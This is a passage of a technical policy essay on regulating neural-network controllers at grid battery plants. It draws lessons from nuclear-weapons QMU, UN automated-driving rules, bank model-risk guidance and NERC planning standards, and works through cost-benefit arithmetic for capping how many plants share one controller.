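The three US weapons laboratories began using a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) in 2001. GAO, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reported in 2006 that the agency in charge of the stockpile had endorsed QMU as its principal method for assessing and certifying weapons without explosive testing.

A weapon works in stages, and each must deliver enough to set off the next. For each critical stage, designers define a gate, the range in which some quantity must fall. The margin M is the distance between the best estimate of that quantity and the nearest edge of the gate. The uncertainty U covers possible errors in both the estimate and the edge. The laboratories want M/U to be comfortably above 1.

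Suppose a first stage must release at least 100 units of energy, and the simulation's best estimate is 130, so M = 30. The estimate could be off by 12 units and the threshold by 9. If the two errors are independent, the usual way to combine them is

U = √(12² + 9²) = 15, so M/U = 2

A cautious analyst who suspects that both errors come from the same flaw in the simulation would add them instead, which gives U = 21 and M/U = 1.4. If ageing materials could introduce a third error of 25 units, the ratio would fall to about 1.03 with the first method and 0.65 with the second, so the same evidence would pass or fail depending on how the analyst combines the errors.

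The ratio also isn't a probability. If the error is bell-shaped and U is one standard deviation, a ratio of 2 means a 2.3% chance of failure. If U is instead wide enough to contain 95% of the possible errors, the same ratio means a chance of about one in 20,000. Readers can learn very little from a ratio if the laboratory doesn't define U.

The battery plants show how misleading the ratio can be when many units share a fault. The simulation predicts that no plants trip, and the grid can absorb a loss of 1,200 MW. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all 31 plants with unseen voltages trip together, which would cost 1,550 MW. The average loss is then 15.5 MW and the standard deviation about 154 MW, so

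M/U = (1,200 − 15.5) / 154 ≈ 7.7

If the error followed a bell curve, a ratio of 7.7 would make failure practically impossible. Here the chance of a cascade is still 1%, because the loss is either nothing or far beyond the limit. If U is instead the largest loss that the evidence cannot rule out, the ratio is 1,200/1,550, or 0.77, and the case fails. A grid regulator that adopted QMU would need to require this second definition of U.

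The weapons assessments rely on past underground tests, non-nuclear experiments and expert judgement, as the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* and its companion chapters explain. The laboratories use this evidence in their simulations and report every year on the stockpile, including whether explosive testing needs to resume. If the ratio of margin (M) to uncertainty (U) is low, they can run more experiments to reduce U or replace parts to increase M. The laboratories mostly judge weapons that they designed themselves, but outside panels have reviewed the method. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed it in 2004.

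The National Academies called QMU sound and valuable, and recommended that the laboratories use it more. They also found its list of gates and margins incomplete, and wanted better methods for identifying and combining uncertainties and tracing them through the simulations. A senior manager at Sandia, one of the three laboratories, told them that uncertainty quantification was a goal and not yet a reality. The National Academies also reported little coordination among the laboratories over which components to analyse.

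The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since its laboratories introduced QMU, so no one has been able to check the ratios against explosions, as a frozen grid simulation could be checked against the next voltage dip. The lack of known failures among weapons with good ratios is therefore weak evidence for the method.

### Automated driving

The closest precedent for the battery problem is a set of United Nations rules for self-driving cars, which rely heavily on neural networks. The rules let manufacturers use simulation as part of the evidence that the cars are safe.

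A UN forum adopted the rules in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They come in two versions because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. The UN notified these countries on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, has no legal force until a country writes it into national law. A country can also decline if it gives its reasons in writing (NHTSA, the US road safety agency, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

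The UN Regulation and the global technical regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems both require the manufacturer to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer does this in a safety case, a documented argument that supports each claim with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. An approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the case, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring the cars after sale. Japan's representative said that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

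Manufacturers usually simulate a drive with a toolchain, a set of linked programs for the car, its sensors and the surrounding traffic. Under UN guidelines, manufacturers should compare simulated and physical tests and justify any extrapolation beyond them, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026). Just before the June vote, delegates were considering a paragraph that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each toolchain (GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal). These requirements are similar to those in the credibility frameworks described earlier, except that an authority can withhold approval if a manufacturer's answers are poor.

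The survey also describes how Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, lets manufacturers simulate some tests with idealised perception, meaning the simulated car detects everything correctly. Good results support only the limited claim that the car brakes well once it detects an obstacle, not that it will detect one. Similarly, a battery simulation that gives each controller perfect voltage readings can't show how the plant would respond to a faulty sensor.

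*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes two weaknesses in how authorities judge toolchains. It calls the European Union's existing rules for automated vehicles a useful baseline but general and qualitative. It also notes that all five credibility approaches it compares were designed for a single model, and that extending them to several linked models raises unsolved problems. A grid simulation has the same difficulty because it links a controller model to models of the plant, the network and the demand.

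Officials were still working out how to apply the UN rules in October 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises papers for meetings that month:

- The United Kingdom listed requirements in the rules that have no matching instructions for assessing them.
- Japan wanted to examine systems in which one neural network does the whole driving task, because engineers find it hard to see how such a network decides or to reproduce what it did.
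- The Netherlands proposed regulating the manufacturer's process for developing and changing AI, partly to avoid approving each updated model again.

The Dutch proposal would suit software that changes every month, but the authority would have to trust the process without seeing each result. A sound process would have to include tests on extreme inputs after every update, since tests on ordinary inputs can miss the effects of retraining.

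The UN rules are too new to have a record of success or failure, but cars approved under local rules have shown what can go wrong. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car braked but struck her. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which pulling over would have been sensible, and the car dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to do so.

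In December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco cut off about 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. Waymo said that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and that the blackout produced more requests than the staff could answer quickly. Each car's behaviour was reasonable by itself, but hundreds of identical systems made the same request during the same event. A simulation of one car at one dark signal would not have shown this problem.

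### Banking

Banks use models to estimate losses on loans, and supervisors worry that wrong or misused models will lead to bad decisions. The main US guidance on this risk dated from 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with a shorter text, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

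The new guidance keeps the main ideas of the old one. A bank should check whether a model's design makes sense, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it. This should include "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get it changed. For example, an engineer who spots a flaw in a grid model but lacks the standing to delay the connection of a new plant has not provided effective challenge.

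When a bank buys a model, the vendor may withhold the code or data, but the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies say the bank should still learn how the model works, check its performance and monitor it. They also tell banks to consider the combined risk of all their models, because several may share an assumption or a data source and go wrong at the same time.

A bank that urgently needs a model may use it before validation is complete, as long as it tells the people who rely on the model about its limitations and adds controls, such as restrictions on its use. A grid operator who has to make an urgent decision is in a similar position.

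The guidance is weaker than the 2011 text in some ways. The 2011 text called for banks to review each model at least once a year, while the new guidance lets the timing depend on the circumstances. It also states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act on unsafe practices or broken laws. It covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The agencies do not define "agentic", so a neural network that acts without human approval could arguably be either covered or excluded.

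Even the stricter guidance did not prevent a failure at JPMorgan Chase. In early 2012 the bank adopted a new model of the risk in a large set of trades, and the computed risk fell by about half. The model went through validation, but the reviewers had no real power to delay it. The bank's own investigators later found that the reviewers had worked under pressure to approve the model quickly, and that a spreadsheet behind it divided by a sum instead of an average. The trades lost more than $6 billion.

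Bank supervisors deal with rare events separately, through stress tests. The Federal Reserve invents a severe recession, applies its own models to each large bank's data, and estimates how much capital the bank would lose over nine quarters. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors are affected. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by 33%, and all 22 banks tested stayed above the minimum capital requirement. The Federal Reserve says these scenarios are not forecasts and gives them no probability, but a bank that would lose more capital in the test has to hold more of it.

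Under this arrangement the supervisor, rather than the bank, picks the scenario and runs the models. Until recently the Federal Reserve also kept its models mostly secret so that banks could not arrange their portfolios to suit them. Banks complained that they could not check a calculation that set their capital requirements, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models and inviting comment on the scenarios. A grid regulator who writes test dips for vendors would face the same choice between secret tests, which vendors could not check, and published ones, which they could tune their controllers to pass.

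A severe scenario can also miss a risk by moving a variable in the wrong direction. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed that interest rates would be low, as they usually are in a recession. Rates rose from near zero to over 4.5% in a year, and in March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. The bank had not been large enough for long enough to have to take the stress test, but a bank with the same bonds could have passed it.

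### What carries over to the grid

How much a grid regulator can copy from other fields depends largely on what evidence each field has about the real system and how quickly that system changes.

| Subject of the prediction | Evidence from the real thing | Pace of change |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor accident | Decades of failure records for pumps, valves and generators | Owners need approval for changes that affect the licence |
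| Weapon performance | More than 1,000 past explosive tests, and continuing experiments | Slow ageing and occasional refurbishment |
| Automated driving | Millions of miles on public roads, including near misses | Frequent software updates |
| Bank losses | Loan losses in past recessions | Portfolios shift every quarter |
| Battery plants in a deep dip | Recorded dips to 0.80 and bench tests | Possibly a new network every month |

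The NRC's approach to shared software suits grid regulation best, because it does not require a failure rate. A grid regulator could require a vendor to analyze what happens if every copy of a controller misbehaves at once, however unlikely the vendor thinks that is. Repeating a calculation under alternative assumptions would also be easy to adopt, since the input-coverage check already does this for a controller's response to unseen voltages.

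The NRC's numerical limits do not transfer to the battery controllers. A limit of one in a million per year is meaningful for pumps because thousands of similar pumps have started or failed to start over decades. The controllers have no comparable record. In the earlier example, the plants went through 30 dips in five years, or about one every two months. If the vendor updates the network monthly and dips arrive at random, about 61% of versions would be replaced before encountering a dip of any depth.

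Bench tests can keep up with monthly updates more easily than human review can, since the 300 random dips behind the earlier 1% bound take only five hours. The NRC often takes months to review a licence change, and by then a vendor on a monthly schedule would have released several newer versions. A regulator therefore has to either slow the updates, as the nuclear industry does, or automate the tests that each update must pass, with a fixed rule for rejecting it.

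The safety case used in automated driving is a good model for presenting the evidence, because it ties each claim to its support and requires the vendor to state where the simulation stops being reliable. Monitoring near misses would also work on the grid. Owners could report every voltage dip in which a controller's command came close to a trip threshold or the fallback logic took over. Near misses would be far more common than trips, although those at 0.85 per unit may not resemble failures at 0.40.

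Driving rules also assume that a vehicle in trouble can reach a safe state, usually by stopping. A battery plant's equivalent is to disconnect, which protects the plant but can bring down the grid if 25 plants do it together. The stalled taxis in San Francisco were a mild example of this problem. A safety case for a single plant could therefore be correct and still leave out the cascade, so the regulator needs one that covers all the plants that share a controller.

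A grid regulator could borrow from banking the rule that the supervisor chooses the severe scenario. Vendors would then be less able to train a network on the voltage dips it will face in the test, particularly if the regulator draws new ones each time. Silicon Valley Bank's failure is a reason to vary the kind of disturbance as well as the depth of the dips, for instance by adding high voltages and repeated faults.

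The 1,200 MW of reserve is partly comparable to a bank's capital, because it makes up for lost generation whatever the cause. But a bank that loses more than expected has time to raise money or cut its dividend during the nine quarters of a simulated recession. The battery plants would respond within 150 milliseconds, before any operator could intervene, so the grid needs its protection in place before the dip begins.

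## Deciding what an uncheckable result permits

When the battery case reaches a regulator, the file might contain a grid simulation, records of 300 laboratory dips without a trip, the vendor's disclosures and a panel's probability estimates, but it will contain no measurement of forty plants in a dip to 0.40. The regulator still has to decide whether all forty may run the same neural network.

### An argument with every step marked

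The modeller can set the file out as a written argument from claim to evidence, as carmakers do in a safety case, and mark the kind of support behind each step:

- "Measured" means that someone recorded it on the real grid, in the conditions the step is about.
- "Tested" means that real equipment did it in a laboratory.
- "Extrapolated" means that it comes from a model used outside the range where anyone has compared the model with measurements.
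- "Judged" means that it rests on somebody's opinion, however carefully collected.

For the battery plants, the claim is that a dip to 0.40 will not make them start a cascade.

| Step | Support | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's dips cover the voltages the plants would receive | Grid simulation, compared with records down to 0.80 | Extrapolated |
| All forty plants run the software that the laboratory tested | Fingerprint of the weights file, compared at every plant | Measured |
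| The tested inverter keeps supplying power | 300 random dips | Tested |
| Settings and hardware at the plants match the tested inverter | Owners' documents | Judged |
| Frequency, battery charge and other shared inputs stay within the tested range | Engineers' opinion | Judged |
| Plants acting together do not trip one another | Closed-loop test with one inverter's current multiplied | Extrapolated |

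The laboratory dips will probably fill most of the pages, but the claim depends on all six steps and can be no more certain than the least certain one. An independent reviewer should look for that step first. The marks suggest where to look but don't rank the steps, because an extrapolation that uses only circuit law can be safer than a test on the wrong software version.

For each step, the reviewer can ask what the file would look like if the step were false. If many plants had wrong settings, the owners' documents might look exactly as they do now. Visiting a few plants would settle the question. If 25 of the 40 plants had a wrong setting, which is the number needed to start a cascade, the chance that five plants chosen at random would all be correct is about 1 in 220.

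A modeller can hide a weak step by merging it with a strong one. For example, "The controller is validated" could cover four rows of the table. A merged step should take the weakest mark of its parts. Missing steps are harder to spot. An argument about the data centres in Virginia, for instance, might have had no row for software that counts voltage dips. The reviewer should also list ways the claim could fail even if every step in the table were true.

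### What TPL-001 does with a simulated cascade

US planners already simulate cascades that have never happened. The main rule is TPL-001-5.1, which became enforceable in July 2023, according to Texas RE's *TPL-001-5.1 Implementation Plan* (2024). NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval of Erratum* (2020) includes the rule's full text. Planners must assess their part of the grid every year against two lists of events. If an event causes a cascade in simulation, what they must do about it depends on which list the event is on.

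"Planning events" include a three-phase short circuit that clears normally, and a single-phase one that lasts longer because a breaker sticks. If the simulation shows a cascade, the planner must write a corrective action plan, which can involve new equipment, changed protection or a limit on how operators run the grid. "Extreme events" are rarer and more severe, and planners simulate the ones they expect to do the most damage. If a simulation shows a cascade, they must evaluate "possible actions" that would make it less likely or less harmful, but they don't have to take any of them.

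The battery dip could fall on either list. Suppose it lasts 150 milliseconds because a relay with no backup failed. A simulated cascade then requires a remedy if the short circuit involved one phase, but only an evaluation if it involved all three, even though the neural network might disconnect the same 1,550 MW in either case.

Other parts of the standard also leave room for a learned controller to escape attention:

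- Planners simulate a generator tripping when its voltage falls below its "known or assumed" ride-through capability, and they must state their assumptions. A planner with no data from the vendor could assume that the plants survive 0.40 and report no cascade.
- Planners must vary some of their assumptions, such as demand or transfers between regions, but the list does not mention how a generator's controls behave. A failure in a single sensitivity case does not require a remedy.
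- The wide-area extreme events include the loss of two generating stations from a shared cause, such as a cyber attack or a problem with "similarly designed" nuclear plants. That is the closest entry to forty plants with one network, but it covers two stations.
- Planners may add events "based upon operating experience", and learned controllers have none in a deep dip.

The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) noted that the previous version did not address events severe enough to disable a large fraction of a region's grid equipment.

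### Why FERC settled for an evaluation

FERC's *Transmission Planning Reliability Standard TPL-001-5* (2020) describes FERC's earlier proposal to require a remedy for some extreme events. In 2009 NERC warned that the failure of a single protection component had caused three significant disturbances in five years. After collecting data on nearly 4,000 buses, it concluded in 2015 that such failures posed a risk that called for action. But NERC wanted only an evaluation when the failure coincided with a three-phase short circuit, because the combination was so improbable.

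In June 2019 FERC objected that NERC had not justified leaving out corrective action plans where a cascade was possible, and proposed to require them. It dropped the proposal in January 2020. NERC had reviewed more than 12,000 protection errors reported since 2011, and only 28 involved three-phase faults. A breaker failed to operate in ten of those, and none of the ten led to an event large enough to require reporting. FERC also rejected the Bonneville Power Administration's suggestion of a two-year pilot to find out whether remedies would be worth their cost.

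The ten cases are weak evidence about consequences. None was severe, but the formula used earlier for clean tests still gives an upper bound of 26% on the chance that the next one is. The cases also happened on a grid with its old controls. Forty identical plants that trip in a deep dip would make the same fault much more harmful but no more frequent, so a count of past faults would not show the added risk.

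FERC was stricter about solar storms. Planners already had to fix weaknesses that appeared in the benchmark storm, but for a supplemental storm that allows for stronger local effects, NERC proposed requiring only an evaluation of possible actions. FERC's *Geomagnetic Disturbance Reliability Standard* (2018) rejected the proposal as contrary to the clear intent of an earlier directive. In Order No. 851, FERC then ordered NERC to require remedies for the supplemental storm too. Balch's *FERC Approves Reliability standard TPL-007-4* (2020) reports that FERC approved the revised standard on 19 March 2020, eight weeks after it had accepted an evaluation for three-phase faults.

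A regulator who wants a remedy for the battery dip therefore has a precedent. Like a solar storm, a shared software fault would affect many sites at once, and nobody can wait until there are enough examples to count.

### Official guidance on AI in grid operation

The guidance on AI published in 2025 and 2026 is voluntary, and most of it concerns management more than evidence. The most detailed is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight other agencies. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. Several recommendations bear directly on the battery plants:

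- Owners should test an AI system on separate equipment, then on more realistic set-ups such as hardware in the loop, before it goes into service.
- They should log its inputs and outputs, and set thresholds for returning control to a conventional system.
- Contracts should let the operator switch AI features off, and vendors should disclose any sign that the AI could take an inappropriate action.
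- Owners should limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

No human can take part in a decision that lasts 150 milliseconds, so a strict reading of the last recommendation would keep neural networks out of the dip altogether. The fallback threshold is more practical. In CISA's example, the fallback starts when an AI system's outputs fall below a performance or safety threshold, but in a dip, a bad command has already reached the inverter by the time anyone can measure its effect. A trigger on the inputs, like the earlier fallback at 0.70, avoids most of that delay. CISA also cautions that current international AI standards mostly address office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

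As of August 2026, no US state utility commission had addressed AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), though Arizona's had opened an inquiry into how utilities use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and expected to hold a workshop in October. NERC has published a non-binding white paper on AI in real-time operations, which the American Public Power Association summarises. The International Society of Automation (2025) has proposed "bright-line criteria" for AI in critical infrastructure. A useful criterion for the grid would be to limit the power any single learned controller runs to an amount the grid can withstand losing.

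The industry is also writing its own framework. In August, EPRI (2026), a research institute funded by utilities, announced SAFERai.power, which will produce a list of risk scenarios and failure modes, evidence templates for vendors and utilities, and an open-source assessment tool. Its founding members include NERC, the grid operators PJM and MISO, Microsoft, and NVIDIA, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. Vendors and utilities could use the templates to present the marked argument described above, if the templates require them to state the kind of support behind each claim.

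### When a limit pays for itself

None of this guidance tells a regulator how much evidence is enough. A cost comparison can, at least roughly. Suppose a dip to 0.40 at full discharge comes once in 50 years and a regional blackout costs $5 billion. The regulator could limit the vendor's controller to 24 plants, which together supply the 1,200 MW that the grid can lose, and have the other sixteen use different controllers. Suppose this costs $3 million a year. If P is the chance that the dip starts a cascade when all forty plants share the controller, the expected loss without the limit is

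(1/50) × $5 billion × P = $100 million × P per year

The limit pays for itself if P is more than 3%.

The 300 clean tests put an upper bound of about 1% on P, which suggests that the limit isn't worth its cost. But the bound applies only if the tests represent the real event. Let c be the regulator's confidence that they do, and q the chance of a cascade if they do not. Then

P = 0.01 × c + q × (1 − c)

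and P stays below 3% only if

c > (q − 0.03) / (q − 0.01)

| Chance of a cascade if the tests are unrepresentative (q) | Confidence needed to allow all forty plants (c) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98.0% |
| 50% | 95.9% |
| 20% | 89.5% |
| 5% | 50% |

More tests of the same kind would barely change this. Even if enough clean dips in the laboratory reduced the 1% to zero, a regulator who feared that a cascade was certain would still need 97% confidence. But with fewer than 99 clean dips, the bound is above 3% even if the tests are perfectly representative.

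Apart from the laboratory result, the table of steps has five rows, and the tests represent the event only if all five hold. If the doubts about them are independent, each row needs a confidence of about 99.6% to give 98% overall. At 99% each, the overall confidence is 95%, and with q at 100% the chance of a cascade is 5.9%, about twice the break-even figure.

This also gives the value of better evidence. Suppose the regulator is 95% confident that the tests are representative, and q is 100%. The limit is then the better choice, at $3 million a year. If the regulator could find out for certain whether the tests are representative, it would impose the limit only in the 5% of cases where they are not, and accept an expected loss of $1 million a year in the rest. The average cost would fall to $1.1 million a year, so certainty is worth up to $1.9 million a year. Visiting five plants and running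 a few more grid simulations would cost far less, although this would not give certainty.

The 3% threshold depends on the inputs. If the dip comes once in 200 years, the threshold rises to 12%. If it comes once in 25 years and the blackout costs $10 billion, the threshold falls to 0.75%. That is below the laboratory's bound, so the limit is worth its cost regardless of what the regulator thinks of the tests.

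The regulator may have no usable probability for deliberate attacks. *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (2024), which concerns nuclear plants, says that analysts can model what follows a given cyber attack, but calls estimates of the likelihood of an attack "controversial at best". The regulator can instead run the same calculation backwards to find how likely an attack would have to be for the limit to pay for itself. If an attacker who found a flaw in the network could trip all forty plants and cause the $5 billion blackout, the threshold would be about one attack in 1,700 years. A regulator may be able to judge whether the risk is above or below that figure without estimating it.

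### Five possible responses

The regulator can combine several conditions, since each deals with a different way for the approval to go wrong.

| Response | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the learned controller | Any fault in the network | Faults in whatever replaces it |
| Limit it to 24 plants | A cascade from a mass trip | Plants that swing from discharge to charge |
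| Deploy it in stages | Wrong settings and problems that appear in mild dips | Faults that appear only in deep dips |
| Monitor it and report unfamiliar inputs | Surprise at conditions nobody had considered | The first deep dip |
| End the approval after an update | Reliance on tests of old software | Faults in the approved version |

Refusing the controller would cost $7.5 million a year if every plant that gives it up costs the same as each of the sixteen. That is $4.5 million more than the limit of 24 costs. The extra money mainly protects against swings, which a smaller limit does for less.

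Capping shared capacity at 24 plants replaces most of the marked argument. The regulator no longer needs to know how the network behaves at 0.40, only that the grid survives the loss of 1,200 MW and that a plant can do no worse than disconnect. But a plant does worse if it swings from full discharge to full charge. If all 24 do this, the grid loses 2,400 MW, and thirteen are enough to start the cascade. Large electronic equipment can change its power this abruptly. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* (2026) describes data centres and cryptocurrency mines that can show rapid load changes, sudden drops or oscillations.

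A limit of twelve plants would also cover swings, for an extra $2.25 million a year at the same cost per plant. That is worth the money if the chance of a mass swing in the dip is more than 2.25%. A cheaper option is a simple relay, outside the network, that disconnects a battery when its power reverses during a dip. This would turn a 100 MW swing into a 50 MW trip, so a limit of 24 would be enough again. The relay has to act quickly, because the grid is exposed to the full swing until it does, and it would not stop plants whose power oscillates without reversing.

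The cap should count copies of the controller, regardless of which vendor sells it. If two vendors license the same network, the plants that use it belong to one group.

Staged deployment, such as starting with ten plants and adding more after two quiet years, would provide little evidence about severe dips, because the chance of a dip to 0.40 in those two years is only about 4%. At six recorded dips a year, the plants would go through twelve mild ones. If no plant trips, the upper bound on the chance of a trip in such a dip is still 22%. Stages are useful for finding installation errors, but they can't justify going past 24 plants. A cascade becomes possible with the 25th plant, and a quiet period provides no evidence about cascades.

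**Monitoring.** Owners could be required to report any input outside the ranges in the approved file, with a log of what the controller did. The reports would show whether the engineers were right about shared inputs, often long before a deep dip. The rule needs a short list of inputs, because staff would soon stop reading frequent reports. If a controller had 100 inputs and each independently left its range on one day in 1,000, forty plants would send nearly four reports a day. Voltage, frequency, phase jump and battery charge would be a reasonable start.

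The approval should name the fingerprint of the controller's weights and lapse when that fingerprint changes. Existing procedures can miss such a change. *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a vendor's update can alter how an AI tool behaves without changing the baseline that utilities keep under CIP-010, NERC's cybersecurity standard for managing changes.

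Expiry could delay an urgent security fix. To avoid this, the regulator could allow an untested version at up to 24 plants while the others keep the approved one. The results of the five hours of automated dips would then determine whether the remaining sixteen plants switch to the new version. Until then, a fault that appears only in the new version could trip at most 1,200 MW, provided that the relay also guards against swings.

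### Precaution, and the cost of asking for the impossible

The argument for precaution is that one possible mistake is much worse than the other. An unnecessary limit wastes $3 million a year, and the regulator can lift it. If the regulator imposes no limit and a cascade is certain in the dip, the expected loss is $100 million a year, $97 million more than the limit would have cost. The people who would lose their electricity also had no part in choosing the controller, while the estimate of c comes partly from people who want the plants to run. A regulator who wants only to minimize the worst possible regret would impose the limit at any cost below $50 million a year, without estimating c.

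That rule ignores probability, so it also justifies a limit against any fault anyone can imagine. Limits against ten such faults, at $3 million a year each, would cost $30 million a year and perhaps prevent nothing. The rule would apply equally to conventional controllers, which could also share an undiscovered fault.

The opposing argument is that nobody can produce the evidence a strict regulator might demand. If approval required a recording of forty plants in a real dip to 0.40, the average wait would be 50 years. The old controllers would stay in service during that time, although they have no such recording either, and the Odessa events showed that conventional controls can also fail in large numbers.

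In the battery example, whether this argument works depends on q. Suppose the conventional controllers are also identical at all forty plants and have a 6% chance of a mass trip in the dip. If the regulator is 95% confident in the tests of the learned controller and puts q at 20%, the learned controller's chance of a mass trip is about 2%. Refusing it would raise the expected loss from about $2 million to $6 million a year, and the replacement would also cost money. But if q is 100%, the learned controller's chance is also about 6%, and switching to it gains no safety. The regulator would need to check the 6% for the conventional controllers as carefully as everything else in the file. An engineer can read a conventional controller's thresholds and correct a bad one, which is much harder with a neural network's weights.

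Neither argument rules out the limit of 24 plants. The limit allows the new controller into service without a recording that nobody can make, and it does not depend on a precise value for c. With 24 plants on one controller and 16 on another, the grid loses at most 1,200 MW if only one group trips, but 2,000 MW if a dip trips both. If the groups have a 2% and a 6% chance of tripping in a deep dip and the faults are independent, both trip in about one deep dip in 800. The limit gives no protection if both controllers have the same flaw.

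Whether to go beyond 24 plants depends mainly on q, the least supported number in the calculation. A vendor could lower q with a mathematical bound on the network's commands across all possible voltages, or with fallback logic that keeps the network from acting during deep dips. With 90% confidence in the tests, the regulator could allow all forty plants if it had good reason to put q below 21%. Until the vendor supplies that reason, the limit is the better default, because it costs a modest $3 million a year and the regulator can lift it with one decision.
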